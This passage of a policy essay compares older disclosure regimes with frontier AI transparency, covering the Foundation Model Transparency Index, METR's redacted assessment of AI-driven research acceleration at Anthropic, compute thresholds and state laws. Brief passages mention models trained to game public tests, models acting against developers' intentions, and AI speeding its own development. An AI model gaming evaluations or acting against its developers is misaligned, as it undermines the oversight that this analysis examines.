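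Part of the mechanism is well supported. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined how journalists and the stock market reacted to the data and found that share prices responded. Studies of this kind look for "abnormal" returns, which are price movements in the days around a release that the market as a whole does not explain. The reaction varied by industry. According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, investors rewarded electric utilities for cutting emissions but did not punish increases, while in the chemical industry they did the reverse. Residents may also have learned from the data. Sanders, an economist, found that new inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution, although earlier researchers had found no effect on households' behavior.

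It is much harder to show that publication caused the fall in emissions. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui tests this common belief using plant-level data on oil refineries. Plants faced other environmental rules in the same years. Companies also reported their own figures, so a fall in reported releases is not quite the same as a fall in pollution. The 45% is therefore best read as an upper limit on disclosure's effect, which may have been much smaller.

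Hospital report cards had clearer and worse effects. Some American states published accurate death rates for heart surgery so that patients could choose better hospitals. But a hospital can lower its death rate by operating on healthier people. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) summarizes research finding that providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, and that costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest.

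In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft incidents, and a separate program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, takes confidential reports. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. Bommasani and colleagues explain that some reporting systems offer confidentiality to encourage people to come forward. A pilot who nearly caused a collision has little reason to say so publicly, but may tell NASA, which does not issue licenses. Flying has become safer for many reasons, including better aircraft, so we can't tell from the safety record alone how much the reports contributed.

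### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, both law professors, think that most disclosure rules fail. They searched the statutes of three states and found several hundred requirements, on subjects from loans and surgery to dog breeding, and reviewed the research on whether such rules help people decide. About one person in a thousand scrolls through the terms of an online contract, and those who do spend a median of 29 seconds on more than 2,000 words. One software company promised $1,000 in its license agreement to a user who responded, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone did. In a large study of breast cancer patients, fewer than half understood their survival rates, although they had consulted many sources and considered the matter important.

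Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that failure is built into mandated disclosure because three groups must all do their jobs well. Lawmakers have to pick a real problem and ask for the right facts, companies have to interpret the rule and comply in good faith, and readers have to find the information, understand it and use it. Lawmakers are also tempted to add a requirement after every scandal, until a notice that was short and useful becomes too long to be of use. Worst of all, in their view, a disclosure rule can displace a better law, because it lets a legislature look as if it has acted. They urge policymakers to work out which problems need a real regulatory response and what kind would help.

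In 2010, Ben-Shahar and Schneider allowed exceptions to their criticism of mandated disclosure. Their best example was the Los Angeles restaurant grade, which anyone can understand, and they cited Jin and Leslie on its effects. Their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, took a harder line, stating that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

That goes further than the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts most of the critique for rules that expect people to study facts and reason carefully, as with the 49 disclosure documents in a typical mortgage closing. But he points out that disclosure can also work by prompting a quick reaction, which the book discusses only briefly. He wants governments to test which disclosures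 work instead of presuming that none do. The research behind the critique is also mostly about ordinary people making unfamiliar choices, such as patients and borrowers, rather than stock market investors like those who reacted to the emissions data.

### What the more successful rules had in common

*Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, is the leading attempt to explain when such rules succeed. Ho and colleagues describe its central idea as "targeted transparency", which means giving people simple information at the moment they decide. The book's model case was restaurant grading, for which it relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. The book's advice may still be right, since diners did respond to the cards, but its best evidence for an effect on health no longer holds up.

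The restaurant cards and the emissions inventory both let people compare one company with another. Inspectors scored every restaurant on the same scale, and every plant reported under the same rules. In Los Angeles, the common format may even have mattered more than the requirement to display the card. Some cities were slow to adopt the county's rule, so display was voluntary there. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose nearly as much in those cities as where it was mandatory, though owners may have expected the rule to reach them soon.

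A common measure is of little use unless someone can act on it. A diner can walk to another restaurant, and an investor can sell shares. Professionals can also act on the information for others. US securities law has for decades made listed companies publish accounts, and although few small shareholders study them closely, analysts and fund managers do. A patient facing surgery is less able to use such information, because they have one difficult decision to make and little time to learn.

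Somebody also has to check the figures. County inspectors, not restaurants, set the grades, and outside auditors examine company accounts. Tobacco shows the risk of leaving an industry free to present its own evidence. But official checks can be unreliable too, as New York's inspectors were. Even an accurate figure can tempt a company to improve the number at the expense of what it measures. Leslie warned that health insurers given a public grade might change their behavior to suit the criteria, even where the criteria were wrong for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He also thought that a single grade would not suit customers who wanted different things.

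### How far AI resembles these cases

A frontier model is harder to grade than a kitchen because people use it for thousands of purposes, so Leslie's doubt about a single grade applies more strongly. Developers also have an obvious way to behave like the hospitals, which is to train their models for whatever tests the public sees. Readers could still compare developers who ran the same tests under the same conditions, even without a combined score.

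The restaurant inspectors also knew what to look for, because doctors had long understood how dirty food makes people ill. For the worst dangers of AI, no comparable record links test results to later harm. Bommasani and colleagues reply that nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage, and that the oil companies' forecasts were good decades in advance. But those predictions rested on well-understood physics, and the same scholars describe AI evaluation as immature, ad hoc and lacking the rigor expected in other fields. An AI test result is therefore weaker evidence than a figure for tons of a chemical, and readers need to know how the developer ran the test before relying on the result. Records of near misses can fill part of the gap, as they do in aviation. Anthropic recorded incidents of this kind during its internal use of Mythos Preview.

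Unlike the tobacco and oil companies, which hid what they knew about the harm their products did, AI developers often do not know what harm their models could do. Anthropic missed Mythos Preview's worst behavior in its early checks, so a rule requiring it to publish everything it knew at that point would not have warned anyone about it. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers can disclose only what they have found out, which is why they want legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Uncertainty also makes dishonesty harder to detect. A tobacco company's files could show that an executive who called for more research already knew the answer, but an AI executive who makes the same call may be sincere.

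In one respect, secrecy matters more with AI than it did in the older cases. University scientists could study smokers and the climate without a company's permission, but they cannot study a model that exists only inside the company developing it. If that company discloses nothing, there may be no independent evidence about the model.

AI models also change faster than what earlier disclosure rules covered. Los Angeles inspected its restaurants about twice a year, which is reasonable for a kitchen. When the US government extended the emissions inventory to more industries in 1998, the public first saw the data in 2000, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland. A delay like that would make a report on an AI model nearly worthless, since the developer would have replaced the model several times. Annual reporting could still suit things that change slowly, such as how a company protects its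 model weights.

Users cannot protect themselves from AI the way diners can avoid a dirty restaurant. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a driver can wear a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. The people who can act on AI disclosures are mostly specialists. This weakens the skeptics' case a good deal, because the fact that people don't read contracts is weak evidence of how a security team would treat news of a dangerous capability. The skeptics' warning about legislatures still applies, because a legislature that has passed a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 may see less need for a stronger law.

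Bubb's advice to test each rule will be difficult to follow for frontier AI. Jin and Leslie had data on thousands of restaurants and dozens of cities that adopted the rule on different dates, yet they appear to have mistaken the end of an egg-borne epidemic for the effect of restaurant grades. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they all change their products constantly. Comparing their safety before and after a disclosure law could hardly separate the law's effect from everything else that happened that year. Evidence about AI disclosure will have to come mostly from individual cases in which someone can trace what a company revealed, who read it and what they did next.

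## Measuring what outsiders cannot see today

Companies withhold a good deal about models that anyone can use, and researchers have measured this since 2023. It is harder to measure what companies know about models that only their own staff can use. The best evidence on these internal models comes from an investigation at Anthropic by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

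### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many products, so the term covers more than frontier models. The researchers choose 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company could publish about its flagship model, such as the five main sources of the data it licensed. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it has published enough. To show what counts as enough, the researchers give each indicator a definition, notes and an example of a disclosure that would earn the point.

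In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, chips and energy. The others covered the model itself, its release, and what happens once people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
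| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by seven companies, the researchers' search for six | 40.69 | 95 |

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed partly to encourage companies to share more. On 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company earned the point, so it was evidently possible to publish most of the information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to write their own reports, and scores rose sharply. Much of the rise came from facts that companies first published in those reports, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

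IBM's 95 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the highest score any company has received. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each. IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and the only one to let outside parties such as auditors see that data. But IBM and the next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, were not among the eight companies that Bommasani and colleagues listed in 2025 as having noteworthy frontier models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in a middle group, along with Amazon, that averaged 36. This means that for most frontier developers, outsiders can find about a third of the information the index covers.

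The whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting effects on society, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Ten of the 13 companies assessed published nothing about their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Releasing a model's weights does not solve the problem. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models were open-weight, had an average transparency score of only 30.

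Companies publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can inflate scores, as OpenAI feared with GPT-6 Astra.

The fall from 58 to about 40 is only a rough measure of the decline. The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. And they had to search for information about Anthropic and Mistral, which had both supplied reports in 2024. Some of Mistral's 37-point loss may reflect the missing report.

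Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes one of these problems. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI lost 14 points, though the questions had changed since the year before. The clearest evidence of a decline comes from a company that stops publishing a fact it used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the top scorers. So some of the decline is real, but 18 points is not a reliable measure of its size.

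### Late and missing documents

The drop in scores coincided with several lapses in documentation. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published the model card (its name for a system card) and technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

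Google eventually published its documents, but OpenAI decided not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 at all. OpenAI may have been right that the model added little danger, but that was its own judgment, and outsiders need something like a system card to check it. The White House promise of 2023 allowed this because it applied only to significant models more powerful than those already on the market.

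### From one unreleased model to several

The index covers only released flagship models, so it does not measure the internal-public gap. This gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released model on the same day.

In summer 2025, the public knew of at least one such gap. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not plan to release that model for months. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argued that such cases would become more common because a company whose model can speed up research has a reason to keep it from competitors. They also thought that the best models might eventually never reach the public.

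OpenAI had at least announced its result, whereas the public learned of Claude Mythos Preview from a leak. At about the same time, OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). When Anthropic published its system card in April 2026, outsiders could finally compare Mythos Preview with the company's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on that year's US mathematical olympiad problems and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were closer, at 94.5% and 91.3%, partly because both models were near the maximum.

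The gap also closed at different speeds for different skills. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 by late May. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* put it only 2.8 points behind Mythos Preview on Anthropic's overall capability index (155.5 against 158.3). But with safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of targets in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anyone who knew only the overall scores would have badly underestimated the difference in hacking ability.

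When a company has not released a model, a rival's model can still show outsiders roughly what the unreleased model can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on expert cybersecurity tasks, and it scored 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. Such comparisons help only while the rivals' models are similarly capable and at least one company releases its best model.

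By autumn 2026, Anthropic had models that the public had never seen, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning.

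Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and of how efficiently Anthropic used it, headcounts, staff surveys and internal documents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

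The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. In its basic form it assumes that

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link them. METR then compared how fast C rose before and after October 2025:

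acceleration = growth per month after October 2025 / growth per month before

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

METR's overall conclusion was more cautious than that interval. Most of the project's staff thought that, on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about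 equally well.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the 80% very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. As a rough illustration, if progress is running at twice the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate.

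The interviews help to explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher said they used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because one person's speed is different from a company's. For example, someone who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run it.

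METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because it had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

### What the unreleased models added

Outsiders already had a rough figure. In the system card for a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

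The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, and 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval. The unreleased models matter more as evidence of whether the pace of progress has changed lastingly. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, used the index to estimate that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The later models' scores kept rising quickly, which made a lasting change of pace look more likely.

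These two possibilities call for different responses. If there was a single jump, society has to adapt to one generation of more capable models. If the pace has changed, every later generation will also arrive sooner. In autumn 2026, Anthropic held most of the evidence that could show which had happened.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The edited version available to the public gave a different impression of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

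In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

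METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version, according to Brinsa. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speedup as about double. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

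Anthropic's public statement was not necessarily false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought it might already have passed 2. This problem is subtler than a missing document, and outsiders could not have found it by reading the public report more carefully.

Outsiders can sometimes find weak reasoning in what a company does publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

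### What Anthropic redacted

In return for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the assessment before publication. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It had submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included:

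- the detailed description of the data that METR had seen, which METR replaced with a summary;
- the analysis of possible bottlenecks;
- material that METR needed to explain its more detailed estimates of the acceleration;
- exactly what was driving the acceleration.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's explanation that it could not even describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to hide. METR did provide a table of important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other companies go faster, while accepting that they made METR's work harder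 to check.

The public therefore has METR's answer but not most of the reasons for it. METR wrote that people would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. There are some grounds for trusting its judgment. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models, and it had publicly criticized Anthropic six months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different figure, and outsiders cannot tell how different.

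### How far behind is the public?

It is possible to convert the internal-public gap into time. If the gap and the growth rate use the same index, then

lag in months = gap in index points / growth in index points per month

Jacob Brinton has estimated that the gap averages about 5 index points. If scores rise by 1.25 points a month, the public is 5 / 1.25 = 4 months behind. The lag would be 5 months if scores rose by 1 point a month, and 2.5 months if they rose by 2. These results are close to the lower end of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months.

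Now suppose that progress doubles in speed. What happens depends on whether companies also release their models sooner.

| Growth per month | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 4 months | 5 points |
| 2.5 points | 4 months | 10 points |
| 2.5 points | 2 months | 5 points |

If companies take as long as before to release a model, the gap doubles to 10 points. To keep it at 5, they would have to halve the delay, which would leave less time for safety testing. METR's wider range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, would produce a gap of 6.5 to 15 points with a four-month delay. A legal deadline set in months has the same weakness, because a company can make more progress before the deadline when development speeds up.

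The calculation is only as reliable as the index. Scores from Epoch AI and Anthropic are not interchangeable, because Anthropic added its own tests to Epoch AI's method. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, and few results link them to the public ones. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores. An average can also hide the most important differences between models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are 2.8 points apart, which is little more than two months of progress at 1.25 points a month, yet Mythos Preview was eight times as likely to produce a working Firefox exploit.

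### How much outsiders can already see

Anthropic has published far more about its unreleased work than readers might expect from these estimates. Its August risk report is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admitted he had been wrong, because almost all of the material was meaningfully new and some of it was alarming. The company also described Mythos Preview at length while withholding it from general release.

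Anthropic has published some measurements of its own acceleration. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each adding eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better code. The company also voluntarily gave METR, an outside group, eleven weeks of access to the evidence, which a company trying to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to do.

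Long documents can still leave out what a reader most needs, as the two versions of the August report show. But because of these documents, specialists know a lot about how Anthropic's models behaved up to a given date. They know much less about what the company has built since then and why it is moving faster.

Benchmark scores may also make the hidden models look more impressive than they are. Companies mostly test tasks that a computer can mark, but much real work has no clear right answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. Naam found that the models handled much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of the real tasks that models could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October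 2026 than forecast.

The starting point affects METR's figure too. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterward would look like an acceleration. Faster growth on an index also doesn't always mean that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more emphasis on reinforcement learning.

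The error could also be in the opposite direction. METR noted that the index had sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing, and that some growth rates had recently risen again. Naam's comparison cannot resolve the question for Anthropic, because he used little or no data from the company, which had not released internal figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

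## Deciding who must disclose, what, and when

Anthropic chose to let METR see its data, then decided how much of METR's report the public could read. A disclosure law takes some of these choices away from the company. It must define which companies it covers, what they must disclose, and when. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models.

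### Training compute

All three states start from training compute. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A standard formula gives a rough total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold at

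D = 10^26 / (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or about 17 trillion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is about 300 times higher.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these N should count only the parameters in use. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. A very capable model can therefore fall below the threshold. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold in the state laws, yet a few months later Bommasani and colleagues counted DeepSeek among the eight companies with noteworthy frontier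 models.

The total must include compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the California statute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If it then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model partway through post-training.

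Dean Ball, who wrote the TIME essay with Kokotajlo, has since argued that compute is a poor basis for deciding whom the rules cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, was a reasoning model. Such models do better when they use more computing power to answer a question, and the threshold counts only the computing power used in training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

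They also list cases in which it is unclear how much compute to count. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier snapshot, so the developer repeats some of the work. A developer may also use one model to write training data for another. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The California statute doesn't specify whether the repeated work or the data generation counts toward the total. Two states with the same threshold could count this compute differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

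As chips get cheaper, the 10^26 threshold will become too broad, because models well behind the frontier will also cross it. The California law partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Compute still has one large advantage, which is that rules can cover a developer before anyone knows what its model can do. The developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and the California definition applies to anyone who has started training intending to pass the threshold.

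A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan give a strong argument against it. If finding a dangerous capability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. It is better to base coverage on something a company cannot avoid by testing less.

### Revenue, research spending and the company as a whole

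To count as a "large frontier developer" under the state laws, a company must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the important duties apply only to these companies. A smaller frontier developer has to publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could conceal an incident without risking them.

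Revenue is easy to check, and the test spares universities and start-ups, but it is a bad measure of what a company may be building. When Ilya Sutskever and two others founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model with almost no revenue. California would not require it to produce a safety framework or report on internal use, and would require a transparency report only when it gave the model to customers. This is very close to the secret project that Ball and Kokotajlo feared. The test is also slow. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

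A spending test would cover both companies earlier. In its July 2025 proposal, Anthropic suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to this year.

Their case for focusing on companies goes beyond picking a better number. Some of the dangers they describe do not come from any single model:

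- A developer guards a powerful algorithm badly, and a foreign government steals it.
- An employee sabotages the systems that are supposed to keep models safe.
- A company quietly abolishes an internal body that was meant to check its decisions.
- A strong model that knows little about biological weapons works with a weaker model that knows a lot.

A report on one model's properties could miss all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where products change constantly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can examine drugs one at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory.

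This is a persuasive argument about what a company should report, but spending has weaknesses as a threshold. Private companies often do not publish their research budgets. Google would have to separate work on general-purpose models from the rest of its research, and the sample wording partly depends on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing humanlike general abilities. A developer that spends little could also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost less than $6 million, though that figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

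The state laws are already something of a hybrid. Whether a developer is covered depends on compute, but a large developer's framework must also describe its internal governance, security and in-house use of models. California's whistleblower rules go further by protecting safety staff who report catastrophic dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The simplest improvement would be to let high spending substitute for high revenue. This would close the gap for rich companies that have no products and add no duties for small developers.

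Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the frontier, and that developers can't be expected to do the job alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules for businesses that use AI can easily become more burdensome than rules for frontier developers. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. A more basic problem for disclosure is that a business using a model, such as a hospital, can report how it uses the model but doesn't know what the developer saw during training.

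### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

The proposals in the TIME essay deal mostly with models that the public cannot yet use. Ball and Kokotajlo thought each proposal could be a law or a voluntary promise.

**Major capabilities.** A developer would tell the public when it first observed a new and major capability, as defined in its own safety plan, but not how it achieved that capability. The announcement could go through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could keep the company's name secret. People would learn, for example, that a model could now break into well-protected computers, but they might not learn how reliably it did so or how many people had access to it. Because the company writes the safety plan, it could also leave a capability out or set a very high threshold for it. Anthropic's difficulty with the phrase "significantly help" in its weapons threshold shows how much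 such definitions leave open to interpretation.

**Training goals.** A developer would publish the principles it trains its models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Users could then tell whether strange behavior was intended or a mistake. Researchers could collect and study the mistakes, and readers could find problems in the document, much as programmers find bugs in open-source code. But such a document describes the company's aims, which the model may not meet. A company could also publish the principles for its public model and train an internal or government model on different ones, unless the rule covered every model.

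**Safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe in its stated use. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to publish redacted safety cases for internal models so that scientists could look for errors, without requiring a regulator's approval. This would reveal more than the other measures because readers could see the company's assumptions. But safety cases are also the easiest to weaken through redaction, because the best evidence is often the most sensitive. After Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its conclusions but not most of its reasons, and the same could happen with a safety case.

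**Whistleblower protection.** The essay recommended starting from the final version of SB 1047, which protected employees who reported extreme risks or violations of law. Such protection can reveal what a company left out of its other disclosures, but it doesn't produce a document, and nobody can predict what an employee will report. Employees can also report only what they know, which may not be much in a company that keeps its teams apart.

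California's SB 53 adopted only whistleblower protection more or less in full. It doesn't require companies to announce a capability or publish their training goals. It requires summaries of risk assessments instead of safety cases, and these summaries may include a company's conclusion but very little of the argument behind it.

### Anthropic's 2025 framework

Anthropic's proposal focused on models that a company was about to release. A covered developer would write and publish a "secure development framework" and certify that it was following the framework. It would also publish a system card with each model, and revise the card if it changed the model substantially. The developer could redact parts of both documents.

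The framework would have to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from models that act on their own against their developers' intentions. Anthropic left cyberattacks by human users off this minimum list. Nine months later, it kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. This is a good reason to let someone update such a list without a new law.

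Anthropic's proposal would protect whistleblowers indirectly. It would ban lying about compliance, so employees who exposed a lie could use existing protections for people who report lawbreaking. An employee who reported a serious danger would have weaker protection if the company had described its practices honestly and the danger broke no law.

A company could comply with all of this and still use a very capable model privately indefinitely. Its framework would describe its general approach, but the system card would be due only at deployment. The proposal also didn't require companies to report incidents or hire auditors. But Anthropic wanted standards to develop over time, and putting existing practice into law would stop a company from abandoning it when its models became more dangerous. The state laws have since gone further than the proposal.

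### What the laws require

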